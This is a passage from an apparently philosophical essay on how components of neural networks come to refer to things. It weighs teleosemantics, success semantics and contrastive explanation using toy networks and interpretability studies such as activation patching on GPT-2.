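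Asking which correlation would help more if it were more reliable doesn't always settle what a unit represents. Shea's example is a network called ALCOVE, which he supposes has learned from feedback to sort objects into two boxes, A and B. Its input units respond to features such as size and brightness, each unit in its middle layer responds to one particular object, and its output units respond to the object's category. Activity in a middle unit for an object in category A correlates both with the presence of that object and with the presence of something in category A. If the network confuses two objects from category A, it still puts them in the right box, so making either correlation more reliable would help equally. Shea therefore appeals to the algorithm, in which the network first identifies the object and then its category. He concludes that the middle unit represents the particular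 object, because saying that it already represented the category would ignore a step in that algorithm.

The same reasoning applies to TaxiGPT. $u_T$ correlates both with being at T and with having T's set of legal moves. If the network treated T as another intersection with the same legal moves, its next move would still be legal, so for that move the test does not settle which of the two $u_T$ represents. Shea's theory gives us a reason to say that $u_T$ represents the intersection, but only if TaxiGPT first computes which intersection it is at and then which moves are legal there.

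The theory also covers cases in which relations among a system's components match relations among things in the world, as distances on a map match distances between places. Such a structural match is part of a component's content only if it helps to explain the system's success. The theory therefore does not yet support the claim that TaxiGPT's directions represent latitude and longitude, because Beckmann and colleagues have not shown that the network uses the spatial layout of its directions.

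All of this relies heavily on the notion of explanation. Shea assumes there is an objective fact about which correlations causally explain a system's success. He accepts that if causal explanation depends on our interests, content does too, but adds that every other science would be in the same position.

### Can content explain success if success defines it?

In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This is no explanation, because having a dormitive virtue is just being able to put people to sleep. Peter Godfrey-Smith in 1996 and Shea in 2007 raised a similar objection to teleosemantics. Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* sets out the objection and tries to answer it.

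Suppose we say that TaxiGPT made a legal move because $u_T$ correctly represented the taxi as being at T, and that $u_T$ represents T because the moves it causes succeed at T. From these two explanations together, we learn only that the move succeeded because the network was in a state that leads to success in such situations. Shea did not think such an explanation was completely empty, since it rules out luck. But it only places the move in a pattern of successful moves and does not explain the pattern.

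Shea's solution in 2007 was to add a condition about information. For $R$ to represent $C$, it is not enough that $C$ explains past success. $R$ must also make $C$ more probable,

$$P(C \mid R) > P(C \mid \text{not } R),$$

for some common natural reason within a limited region, and this correlation must be part of the evolutionary explanation of why the system exists. Because the definition of correlation does not mention success, saying that a state represents something now tells us more than that it leads to success.

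Artiga doubts that this helps. Correlations are very common, and a signal can correlate with failure as well as with success. For example, female fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash to attract mates, and a predatory species imitates their flashes to lure males and eat them. When a male sees a flash, his brain state makes it more probable that a willing female is nearby, but also that a predator is. True and false signals of the same type also carry the same information, so it is hard to see how information could explain why acting on the true ones succeeds.

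Artiga also argues that the extra condition excludes some genuine representations. A bee might perform a dance that no bee has performed before, indicating a place where there is no nectar. The dance has never correlated with nectar there, but it still seems to mean something. Standard teleosemantics can allow for this, because natural selection favoured a general rule for matching dances to places rather than each dance separately.

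Artiga's main reply to the original objection is that teleosemantics defines content by *past* success. An elephant's tusks are an adaptation because they helped its ancestors, but they are no longer an advantage now that people hunt elephants for ivory. Calling a trait an adaptation therefore doesn't imply that it is useful today. Likewise, saying that a state has a certain content doesn't imply that acting on it will succeed this time, so the content can help explain the success when it does. Artiga adds that content also requires a producer and a consumer that evolved to work together. And whether a representation is true depends on how things are now, not on whether anyone succeeds.

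Millikan also replied to Shea. She agreed that citing a true representation rules out other causes of the success, but thought this was worth more than Shea allowed. On her view, we need information to explain how a signal's producer gets things right, but not why acting on a true signal succeeds.

The appeal to past success works well for networks because training ends at a definite point. Rides in the training data determine what $u_T$ refers to, and we can then use its reference to explain success on later rides. But this explanation is still rather thin. We learn from it that the network is responding as it did in training, and that the response suits the taxi's location now as it did then, but not how the network produces the right response.

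Shea's 2018 theory does better here, because it bases content on the role of correlations in causal explanations, not on the role of content itself. This suggests how to remove the circularity from the proposal that a component refers to something if its referring to that thing explains the network's success. We should say instead that a component refers to something if its *correlation* with that thing explains the network's success, through the steps by which the network arrives at its output.

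### An upside-down map

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) denies that representation requires any connection with success. He claims that meeting four conditions together is sufficient for an internal state $R$ of a system to represent a feature $z$, but he does not claim that it is necessary.

1. $R$ carries information about $z$, so that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
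2. The system can exploit this information, by making its $z$-related behaviour depend on $R$ in a way that fits what $R$ is supposed to represent.
3. Exploiting the information enables the system to behave robustly in relation to $z$, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt the behaviour.
4. $R$ is among the causes in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The last two conditions exclude irrelevant information. A map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but what travellers do with the map has nothing to do with ink, so the map does not represent the ink.

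The third condition requires robust behaviour, which need not be successful. Yetman asks us to imagine someone who lines up a map's compass rose opposite to his compass and makes only half of the right turns that the map calls for. He will reliably get lost, partly because of the map. If representation required success, we would have to say that he isn't using a map, which Yetman considers obviously false. In another example, a map shows Toronto's highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. Someone who drives only on highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that neither correct nor incorrect representation explains anything without an account of how the system uses it. He therefore rejects Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of misrepresenting.

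Defenders of these theories have a good answer to the highway example. The driver succeeds because the map shows the highways correctly, and its errors about other streets make no difference because he never relies on them. Kitcher gave the same defense of successful theories that contained false but idle assumptions.

The upside-down map is a problem for theories that tie content to *present* success, but teleosemantics and Shea's theory are not theories of that kind. Suppose that after training, an engineer rewires TaxiGPT's output so that it turns right whenever it would have turned left, and vice versa. TaxiGPT will now make many illegal moves, but $u_T$ still refers to T because it acquired its content in training. A printed map is also not a good test of these theories, because its content comes from the people who made it, whereas nobody has assigned contents to TaxiGPT's directions.

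These theories also need a standard for what counts as failure. If engineers trained a network to make illegal moves, it would need to track the taxi's location just as TaxiGPT does. Passengers would regard every ride as a failure, but the network would be succeeding by the standard it was trained to meet, and its directions could refer to intersections because of that success.

The two sides therefore disagree only about states that have never contributed to success by any standard that shaped the system. For example, a network that came about by accident might keep track of its location on a map of Manhattan and use this to make illegal moves. It appears to meet Yetman's conditions, but on Shea's theory its states represent nothing. Many people will side with Yetman, though Shea thinks that intuitions about the contents of such states deserve little weight. Such a network is also extremely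 unlikely to exist, since tracking thousands of intersections does not happen by chance.

Leaving success out of the theory also brings back the disjunction problem. $u_T$ carries information about the condition "at T, or at X late in a long ride", and the network responds to $u_T$ in the same way in both situations. So $u_T$ seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions for representing the disjunction. Yetman says he is asking only whether language models represent anything, not what they represent. A defender of success can accept his conditions as an answer to his question and still argue that we need past success to explain why $u_T$ refers to T.

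## Why background conditions explain success too

According to teleosemantics, $u_T$ refers to the intersection T because the moves that $u_T$ caused in training succeeded when the taxi was at T. But their success also depended on background conditions such as the layout of the streets and the power supply, so we still need to explain why $u_T$ refers to T and not to one of these conditions.

The same difficulty arises for causes in general. John Stuart Mill wrote in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the cause of a phenomenon "is the assemblage of its conditions". A fire may need oxygen as much as it needs a dropped cigarette, but we normally mention only the cigarette when we explain the fire. Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* traces the difficulty to Mill's observations that every event depends on an enormous number of factors and that we cite very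 few of them when we explain it. Philosophers call the task of explaining why we cite so few the problem of causal selection, after the title of Germund Hesslow's chapter in Hilton (1988), *Contemporary science and natural explanation*.

Mill thought that the choice of which condition to call the cause was "capricious", and that people mostly leave out the conditions their listeners already take for granted. Many later philosophers have agreed. Franklin-Hall discusses a case from Kenneth Waters that shows how easily the choice can shift. Suppose that both a gene and the temperature at which a fruit fly develops affect the colour of its eyes. If a biologist compares a red-eyed fly with purple-eyed flies that have a different version of the gene, the gene explains the red eyes. If she compares the same fly with genetically identical flies that developed at another temperature, the temperature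 explains them.

Others think the choice has a rationale. Farrell (2023), in *Causal selection in context*, reports agreement that scientists' interests play some role, but disagreement about whether this makes the choice capricious. Ross, in *Causal Control*, argues that medical researchers select the causes of a disease by the type of control each has over it, which is partly objective. Franklin-Hall's own proposal is that a good explanation cites the package of causes that makes the outcome most stable for the least content.

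The dispute matters here because any problem with how we choose explanations is also a problem for a theory that defines reference in terms of explanation. If that choice depends only on what an audience already knows, then what a component refers to also depends only on what the audience knows. But $u_T$ surely doesn't stop referring to T when an engineer starts to wonder about the power supply.

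### Obstacles nobody thought of

Robert Brandom raised a version of this problem in 1994 for success semantics, which holds that true beliefs guarantee successful action. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) illustrates his objection with someone who correctly believes that she has poured water into her flask. The flask has a hole in it, so she gets nothing to drink, even though all of her beliefs may have been true. We could suppose that she also believed, falsely, that there was no hole, but the cap might instead have been stuck, or something in the water might have made it undrinkable. Brandom thinks that the possible obstacles are endless, and that it is implausible that anyone has a belief about every one of them.

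J. T. Whyte's solution was to give her a single extra belief, that nothing will get in the way. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, argues that this fails however we define the belief. Suppose we define it as a belief that people need before they are willing to act. Someone who goes to the cupboard for cookies must not believe that it is locked, but she need not believe that it is unlocked. People also attempt things that they think have only some chance of working. So a belief that is merely necessary for acting would not guarantee success even if it were true.

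We could instead define the extra belief as whatever belief would, together with the others, guarantee success. If beliefs $B_1, \dots, B_n$ lead to action $A$, the extra belief then amounts to "if $B_1, \dots, B_n$ are true, $A$ will succeed". Together with $B_1, \dots, B_n$, this entails by definition that $A$ will succeed, regardless of what those beliefs are about. Brandom concludes that the addition saves the theory only by making it trivial. Using the theory's own method to find out what the extra belief says, we learn only that it covers whatever else success requires.

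González de Prado Salas thinks this charge of triviality is too quick, because we can learn something by comparing different actions based on the same belief. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. If he tries to make a meal by cooking rotten pasta in it, he will fail even though his belief is true. But he could still use the water to set a thermometer to 100°C, so the comparison shows that the state of the pasta is not part of what he believes about the water. Similarly, a lot of salt would raise the boiling point and spoil the thermometer reading, but would not harm the pasta.

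However, very low air pressure would spoil both actions. We could find a third action that low pressure does not affect, but somebody might knock over the pot and ruin all three. González de Prado Salas argues that we can never be sure we have removed every such condition, particularly for young children and animals, who do only a few things with each representation. The method may leave us with the content "the water is boiling and nobody is about to knock over the pot".

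TaxiGPT is in the same position as the animals, because all it does is predict the next turn. Comparing destinations helped to single out T as the referent of $u_T$, and it also excludes some obstacles from what $u_T$ represents. If roadworks close the street to the left, for example, only the moves to the left fail. But suppose that T is the crossing of two one-way streets and the city reverses both. Every move that used to be legal at T is now illegal. Comparing actions would then give $u_T$ the content "the taxi is at T and the city has not reversed the streets", so $u_T$ would misrepresent the situation after the change, even with the taxi at T. It seems much better to say that the network represents the taxi's location correctly and that the streets have changed.

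Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel proposed another solution in 2003. They argued that someone who succeeds in an action is in a position to know that nothing prevented it, and so implicitly believes this. González de Prado Salas replies that this argument supplies beliefs only when actions succeed, but the theory needs a false belief to explain why an action fails. Someone who has just failed to drink from her flask is not in a position to infer that it had no hole.

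### Making success more likely

Nanay gives up the claim that truth guarantees success. He also restricts the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that directly guide an action. When someone reaches for an apple, a pragmatic representation of its position, size and weight guides her hand. Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs. Someone who has practised throwing a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left will miss at first when she takes them off. She improves after a few throws because the representation guiding her throw changes, while her beliefs about where the basket is stay the same.

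On Nanay's account, the content of a pragmatic representation is the condition $C$ that makes the action it guides more likely to succeed,

$$P(\text{success} \mid C) > P(\text{success} \mid \text{not } C),$$

regardless of what else is going on in the agent's mind. (He adds a clause to pick out the whole action, such as grasping the apple, and not a part of it, such as reaching.) An apple might still explode when someone touches it, but she is more likely to get hold of it if she has its position right. The account seems to suit networks, since a direction that steers the next move resembles a pragmatic representation more than it resembles a belief.

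González de Prado Salas objects that too many conditions make success more likely. A frog in the Northern Hemisphere, for example, might represent a fly as being at $S_1$ and shoot out its tongue there. It is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is in the Northern Hemisphere than if it isn't. It is also more likely to catch the fly if the fly is slightly to the right of $S_1$ than if it isn't there, because the tongue sometimes drifts and "not there" includes the rest of the universe. But a fly slightly to the right of $S_1$ is not at $S_1$, so the inequality allows the frog's state to have contents that contradict each other.

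We might choose the condition that raises the probability the most, but this brings back the background conditions. Suppose that the frog catches 95% of flies at $S_1$ in still air and 20% in a gust of wind, and that gusts affect a fifth of its attempts. Then

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{fly at } S_1) = 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.80,$$

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{fly at } S_1 \text{ and no gust}) = 0.95.$$

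The condition that makes success more probable includes the absence of wind. Adding that no falling leaf gets in the way raises the probability further, and we can keep adding such conditions until success is certain. But then we are back to the theory Nanay wanted to replace.

Nanay could say that the fly's being at $S_1$ raises the probability the most in normal circumstances. He would then need an account of normal circumstances that does not depend on what the frog represents. González de Prado Salas points out that, with such an account, we could keep the original theory and say that truth guarantees success in normal circumstances, so we would no longer need probabilities.

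A master's thesis from the University of Alberta, also called *Success Semantics*, extends Nanay's idea from single pragmatic representations to whole sets of beliefs. This may help with beliefs that guide action only in combination, but it is less clear how it would help with the wind, which isn't one of the frog's states.

### More conditions than objects

Simon Blackburn's version of success semantics comes closest to the proposal about networks, because it defines reference directly. On his view, a component of a representation refers to an object if actions based on representations with that component typically succeed, when they do, at least partly because of something about the object. This allows for actions that fail despite true beliefs. But actions also succeed partly because there is oxygen, which would mean that we are always referring to oxygen. To avoid this result, Blackburn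 suggests that we might stress that explanation is contrastive.

González de Prado Salas takes this to mean that we can discount the conditions that every successful action needs, and replies that not every background condition is like this. A bird may need certain atmospheric conditions to catch flying insects but not to catch worms under water. We could instead leave the weather out of an explanation of how the bird catches insects, but someone interested in the aerodynamics of flight would include it and might leave out the insect's path, even though that path may well be part of what the bird represents. He doubts that there is a principled way to decide how much an explanation should include, so his objection to Blackburn is another form of the problem of causal selection.

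Teleosemantics is supposed to do better because it relies on natural selection to determine what a state is about. Davies (2001) argues in *The Excesses of Teleosemantics* that natural selection does not settle this. A mechanism's past success typically depended on more things than the objects its states are about. For instance, bees that followed a dance found nectar because there was nectar at that spot, but also because the air could support their wings and no storm blew up. Defenders of teleosemantics have to single out some of these conditions and ignore the others. Davies thinks this makes their explanations ad hoc, and that the theory then loses the scientific respectability they hoped to borrow from evolutionary biology.

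Training does not solve this problem for TaxiGPT. The streets at T ran in the same directions throughout the training data, and this helps explain the success of every move that $u_T$ caused there, just as the taxi's being at T does.

Shea's requirement that a state carry information about whatever it represents answers part of Davies's objection. Bees danced differently depending on where the nectar was, but the air could support their wings whichever dance they performed, so the dance carried no information about the air. Similarly, $u_T$ carried no information in training about whether the streets had been reversed, because they never were. There are independent reasons to think that a representation has to vary with what it represents, so the requirement is not ad hoc. It rules out conditions that never change, but not conditions that vary together with the right one, such as the location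 of the flowers that produce the nectar.

### The hemisphere network

These background conditions are all outside the agent, and they make it hard to say what a state refers to. A network also has internal background conditions, which make it hard to identify the component that does the referring.

A very small network shows this. It takes the name of a city and outputs "north" or "south" according to the city's hemisphere. Component $h$ is $+1$ for northern cities and $-1$ for southern ones. Component $g$, the gain, is always 1. The network outputs "north" if $h \times g$ is positive and "south" if it is negative, and chooses between them with equal probability if it is zero. If anything in this network refers to a city's hemisphere, it is $h$. The gain has a similar function to the rescaling step in TaxiGPT.

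Suppose we test the network on equal numbers of northern and southern cities. It gets every answer right. If we set $h$ to zero, the product is zero for every city, so the network guesses at random and its accuracy falls to 50%. Setting $g$ to zero has the same effect. So it is just as true that the network succeeds because $g$ is 1 as that it succeeds because $h$ tracks the hemisphere.

Requiring information does separate them. Yetman measures the information that two variables carry about each other as

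$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know $Y$. With equal numbers of northern and southern cities, our initial uncertainty about a city's hemisphere is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. Learning $h$ removes all of it, so $h$ carries one bit of information about the hemisphere. Learning $g$ removes none of it, because $g$ is 1 for every city, so $g$ carries zero bits.

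Yetman gives an example with the same structure. His map of Toronto enables him to navigate, but so do his glasses. He uses the example to show how little he means by "enables", but it also raises the question of why the glasses don't represent Toronto. The best answer seems to be that they carry no information about it. The lines on his map depend on how the streets run, but his glasses would be the same if the streets ran differently.

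### A gain that carries information

Now suppose that the gain is not constant but depends slightly on $h$:

$$g = 1 + 0.1h.$$

| City | $h$ | New $g$ | $h \times g$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | $+1$ | 1.1 | $+1.1$ | North |
| Southern | $-1$ | 0.9 | $-0.9$ | South |

The network still gets every answer right, and $g$ is still necessary, since setting it to zero cuts accuracy to 50%. But $g$ now also carries one bit of information about the hemisphere, as much as $h$ does. A probe could identify the hemisphere from $g$ perfectly by checking whether $g$ is greater than 1.

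The network's answer nevertheless doesn't depend on the information in $g$. The network needs $g$ to be positive, but for a given city it gives the same answer for any positive value, whether 0.9, 1.1 or 50. Similarly, if Yetman's lenses darkened in sunlight, they would be darker on broad avenues than on narrow streets, and so would carry some information about where he was. He would still get lost without them, but he would not be navigating by their tint.

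Yetman's conditions give the right result here if we apply them as he states them. He requires that the system's exploiting the information enable its behaviour, and the hemisphere network does not exploit the difference between 0.9 and 1.1. The difficulty is in testing whether a network exploits information. Yetman says that if a suitably simple probe can decode some information, we may conclude that the network can exploit it. The new gain reasonably passes this test, since a later component could easily have compared $g$ with 1, but passing doesn't show that the network does exploit the information. A researcher who decodes the information and then finds that setting $g$ to zero ruins the network's performance may well conclude, wrongly, that the network uses the information. Setting $g$ to zero removes both the information and the positive factor, and only the loss of the positive factor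 does any damage.

### Real components that work like the gain

Some components of language models seem to carry no information about the subject of the text, yet removing them badly damages performance. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, Sun and colleagues found that a very small number of activations are far larger than the rest, in some cases about 100,000 times larger, and have nearly the same values whatever the input. When they set these activations to zero in Llama-2-7B, its average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from about 69% to about 37%. When they instead set them to their average values, accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the activations serve as fixed bias terms, constants that a network adds to its calculations.

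The same substitution gives the right result in the hemisphere network. The average of $h$ over equal numbers of northern and southern cities is 0, so setting $h$ to its average reduces accuracy to 50%. The average of $g$ is 1, even in the version that carries information, so setting $g$ to its average changes none of the answers. Replacing a component with its average removes its variation but keeps the constant part, whereas setting it to zero removes both. But the size of the effect depends on the inputs. If 90% of the cities were northern, the average of $h$ would be 0.8 and the network would answer "north" every time. It would still be right for 90% of the cities, so $h$ would look much less important than it is.

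Xiao and colleagues had found something similar in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier positions in the text, giving each position a weight. Many heads give a large share of their weight to the first few positions, which the paper calls attention sinks, even when the words there have little to do with what comes next. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a long book and let it attend only to the 1,024 most recent tokens (words or parts of words). Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to over 5,000. When they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, it was 5.40. When they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60. The model's performance depended on having tokens in the first four positions, but it made little difference which tokens they were.

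The most extreme case is a single weight among the roughly seven billion in Llama-7B. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reports that removing it left the model unable to produce sensible text and cut its average accuracy on standard tests from about 70% to about 35%. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less damage. Once training is over, a weight is the same for every input, so this "super weight", like the original gain, carries no information about what any particular text says. Yet a test based on necessity alone would rank it among the best candidates for reference in the model.

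A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. Barbero and colleagues argued in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that an attention sink at the first token lets a head do almost nothing, which prevents information from different words from mixing too much. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues gave each head a gate that could turn down its output, and the average share of attention going to the first token fell from about 47% to about 5%. This supports Barbero and colleagues' explanation, because it would be hard to see why the gate should make the sinks mostly unnecessary if they were there to represent something in the text.

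Massive activations are slightly more informative than the original gain, though. They typically occur at the first token and a few others, such as an early full stop. Their values at the first position are nearly constant across different texts, so they carry almost no information when we look only there. But when we compare positions within one text, they carry information about which position comes first, and attention heads seem to use this to place their spare attention weight. A massive activation therefore arguably represents a position in the text. But if zeroing one made a model fail at questions about Manhattan, that would be no reason to think it represented anything in Manhattan.

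## Contrastive explanation and the choice of comparison

Someone who asks why something happened usually has an alternative in mind. A fire inspector may want to know why one house burned down rather than the identical house next door. Oxygen doesn't explain the difference, because there was just as much of it next door. Philosophers call the alternative the foil, and an answer to "why this rather than that?" a contrastive explanation. Simon Blackburn hoped that contrast would keep success semantics from implying that we always refer to oxygen. Contrast might also keep us from concluding that a network's constant gain refers to something.

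### From emphasis to foils

Fred Dretske pointed out in 1972 that emphasis can change whether an explanation is true. In his example, Clyde will inherit a lot of money if he is married by the age of thirty, so he marries Bertha. It is true that he *married* Bertha in order to inherit, but false that he married *Bertha* in order to inherit, because marrying anyone else would also have met the condition. The first emphasis contrasts marrying with staying single, and the second contrasts Bertha with other possible wives.

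Van Fraassen's *Pragmatics of Explanation* (1980) presents a general theory in which an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a topic, a contrast class (the topic and its alternatives) and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of factor counts as an answer. The chapter *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) shows that whether an answer explains the topic can depend on the alternative. "Because he was hungry" may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than the pear.

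Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put no adequate limit on what may count as relevant. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) supplied a limit by requiring a causal difference. Lipton starts from the view that we explain events by giving their causes. Under his Difference Condition, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P for which there is no "corresponding event in the history of not-Q". The history of not-Q is whatever led up to Q's not happening.

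Suppose Smith had syphilis and later developed paresis, a form of paralysis that syphilis can cause, but Jones did not develop paresis. If Jones never had syphilis, then Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had syphilis, it doesn't explain the difference, even though it caused Smith's paresis. Smith's paresis also depended on his having a nervous system and enough oxygen to stay alive, but Jones had these too, so they don't explain the difference either.

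Lipton adds in *Making a Difference* that choosing Jones as the foil holds fixed every similarity between the two men, including those nobody has noticed. This makes contrast an attractive way to deal with background conditions. Robert Brandom objected to success semantics on the grounds that the possible obstacles to an action are endless, so we could never list them all, but a suitable foil removes the need to list them.

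### The comparison already in teleosemantics

Teleosemantics has a similar device. In Artiga's statement of the theory, the condition a signal represents must both explain past success and be "specific to" signals of that type. Shea's 2007 definition includes the same requirement.

Artiga's example is the white-browed scrubwren, which gives a trill call when a predator approaches. Other scrubwrens that hear the call flee. In the past, fleeing helped them survive both because there was danger nearby and because the air could support their wings. But the birds needed the air just as much when they responded to other calls, so in Lipton's terms, the air cannot explain why fleeing was worthwhile after a trill rather than after some other call. This partly answers Davies's complaint that teleosemantics has no principled reason for ignoring conditions like the air.

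The requirement works less well when there are few signals to compare. If scrubwrens had only the trill, we would have to compare it with silence. This comparison would still exclude air from the trill's meaning, because birds also need air when none of them is calling. But suppose fleeing birds survive only if there are bushes to hide in, and don't need bushes at other times. Then the presence of bushes is specific to the trill, and the trill might mean "there is danger, and there are bushes nearby".

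Comparing TaxiGPT's thousands of intersection directions excludes the power supply from what any one of them represents, because they all depend on it. But some background conditions are specific to one direction. The moves that $u_T$ prompted in training succeeded partly because the streets at T ran the usual way, which made hardly any difference to moves elsewhere in Manhattan. Specificity alone therefore does not stop $u_T$ from meaning "the taxi is at T, and the city has not reversed the streets there". To rule that out, we still need to require that a state carry information about what it represents.

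### Oslo rather than Lima

Suppose we want to know why the hemisphere network answers "north" for Oslo rather than for Lima. The causes of Oslo's answer include $h = +1$ and the gain, $g = 1$. The gain is also 1 when the network processes Lima, so it doesn't explain the contrast. Only $h$ does, because it is $-1$ for Lima, so nothing corresponds to Oslo's $+1$.

Lipton requires a difference between what happened in the two cases, whereas David Lewis asked only for a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton objects that on Lewis's account, India's failure to store food could explain why there was a famine in India rather than in Egypt even if Egypt had no stores either, because India's empty stores would not have caused a famine in Egypt. Lewis's account would likewise count the gain as explaining the contrast even though the gain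 is 1 for both cities, because its value while the network processes Oslo has no effect on the network's answer about Lima.

A foil can also help us decide what $h$ refers to. Oslo and Lima are in different hemispheres, but they also differ in continent and language, so $h$ could be tracking any of these. Bogotá is a better comparison for Lima. It is in the northern hemisphere, but both cities are Spanish-speaking capitals in South America, so language and continent can't explain a difference in $h$ between them.

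The second version of the network, whose gain is 1.1 for northern cities and 0.9 for southern ones, is harder. A gain of 1.1 is one of the causes of the answer for Oslo, and Lima has no such gain, so under this description the Difference Condition lets the gain explain the contrast. We could instead describe the cause as a *positive* gain, which Lima also has, but then we need a reason to prefer that description. Lipton saw that his condition needed some restriction on how we describe causes and a definition of "corresponding", but he left both problems open.

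Patching solves the problem for this network. We process Oslo again, replacing one component's value with the value it had for Lima.

| Run | $h$ | $g$ | $h \times g$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | $+1$ | 1.1 | $+1.1$ | North |
| Lima | $-1$ | 0.9 | $-0.9$ | South |
| Oslo with Lima's gain | $+1$ | 0.9 | $+0.9$ | North |
| Oslo with Lima's $h$ | $-1$ | 1.1 | $-1.1$ | South |

Using Lima's gain leaves the answer unchanged, whereas using Lima's $h$ reverses it. (The answer would also be "south" if we let the gain adjust to the new $h$.) So the two runs do differ in gain, but that difference doesn't explain why their answers differ. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) has a good analogy for information of this kind. If you throw block letters into a pond, someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples which word they spelled,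 but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

Patching also comes close to the comparison Lipton considers ideal, between Smith and Smith as he would have been without paresis. We use Jones because we have no access to this other Smith. But we can run a network on Oslo as often as we like and change only one component each time.

Jonathan Schaffer's theory of causation helps to describe the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, most philosophers take causation to relate two things, but Schaffer argued in 2005 that it relates four: a cause, an effect, and an alternative to each. A full causal claim has the form "$c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$". A gain of 1.1 rather than 0.9 does not cause the answer "north" rather than "south", but a gain of 1.1 rather than 0 does cause the answer "north" rather than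 a random guess. The simpler claim that the gain causes the answer omits these alternatives, which determine whether the full claim is true.

We also have to specify the effect precisely. Replacing Oslo's gain with Lima's reduces the product by 0.2, from 1.1 to 0.9, which is a tenth of the difference between the two cities' products. If we asked why the product is 1.1 rather than $-0.9$, the gain would be a small part of the explanation after all.

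### The same network with another foil

Suppose a copy of the original network differs only in that its gain is always 0. The copy guesses at random. Why does the original answer correctly about Oslo rather than guessing like the copy?

Since $h$ is $+1$ in both networks, it can't explain the difference between them. The gain can, because it is 1 in one network and 0 in the other. Patching confirms this: giving the original network the copy's gain makes it guess, while giving it the copy's $h$ changes nothing. The gain is the right answer to the question. An engineer repairing the copy would need to know about its gain, just as a mechanic needs to know why a car is smoking rather than running normally.

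We could also make a copy whose gain is normal but whose $h$ is always 0. This copy guesses too, but compared with it, $h$ explains why the original is correct. So even "why correctly rather than at random?" has no definite answer until we say which guessing network we mean. Lipton illustrates the general problem with a famine. India might have had no famine because there was no drought, or because the government had stored more food. The low food stores explain the famine if we compare India with other countries that had a drought, but the drought explains it if we compare this year with earlier years, when the stores were just as low.

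### Mary rather than John

Interpretability researchers rely on contrast when they construct pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object.

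"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right name is Mary. It compares the two names' logits, the scores the model gives them before it converts all its scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, and the average difference in its favor was 3.56. A difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

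This measure has a built-in foil because it concerns why the model predicts Mary rather than John. It does not cover why the model predicts Mary rather than "him" or "the", and the average probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The audit probably used a stricter standard than preferring Mary to John, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

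*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains why it helps to subtract one name's score from another's. If a head raises the scores of all names equally, it helps explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "the", but not why it predicts "Mary" rather than "John". Subtracting John's score from Mary's cancels the head's effect.

For each sentence, Wang and colleagues also made an altered version with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The altered version has the same grammar, store and drink, but no single obvious recipient. They then used a method they called path patching, in which they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output, only along chosen paths through the network, with that head's output on the altered version.

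Three heads near the end of the network had by far the largest direct effect in favour of Mary over John. Wang and colleagues called them name movers, because they attend mostly to Mary and copy whichever name they attend to. Working backwards, they found four heads that steer the name movers away from John, and other heads that detect that John's name has already appeared. Their full explanation includes 26 heads. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the model kept 87% of the original difference between the two names.

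Wang and colleagues averaged over the partner sentences, in which no name is repeated. An average keeps whatever is constant among the sentences, and in the original sentences one name always occurs twice. Averaging over the original sentences would therefore have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs for the task.

Wang and colleagues did not try to explain the model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, although knocking out all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task. Like the gain, this layer may be indispensable without representing anything about Mary or John.

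Choosing the pairs carefully can also help identify what a component represents. The heads that detect a repeated name might pass on either the name itself or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with different position information. The preference for Mary over John fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the four steering heads directly. When they instead used sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions, the fall was less than 8% as large. These heads seem to mainly indicate the position of John's name rather than the name itself.

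### Different foils, different heads

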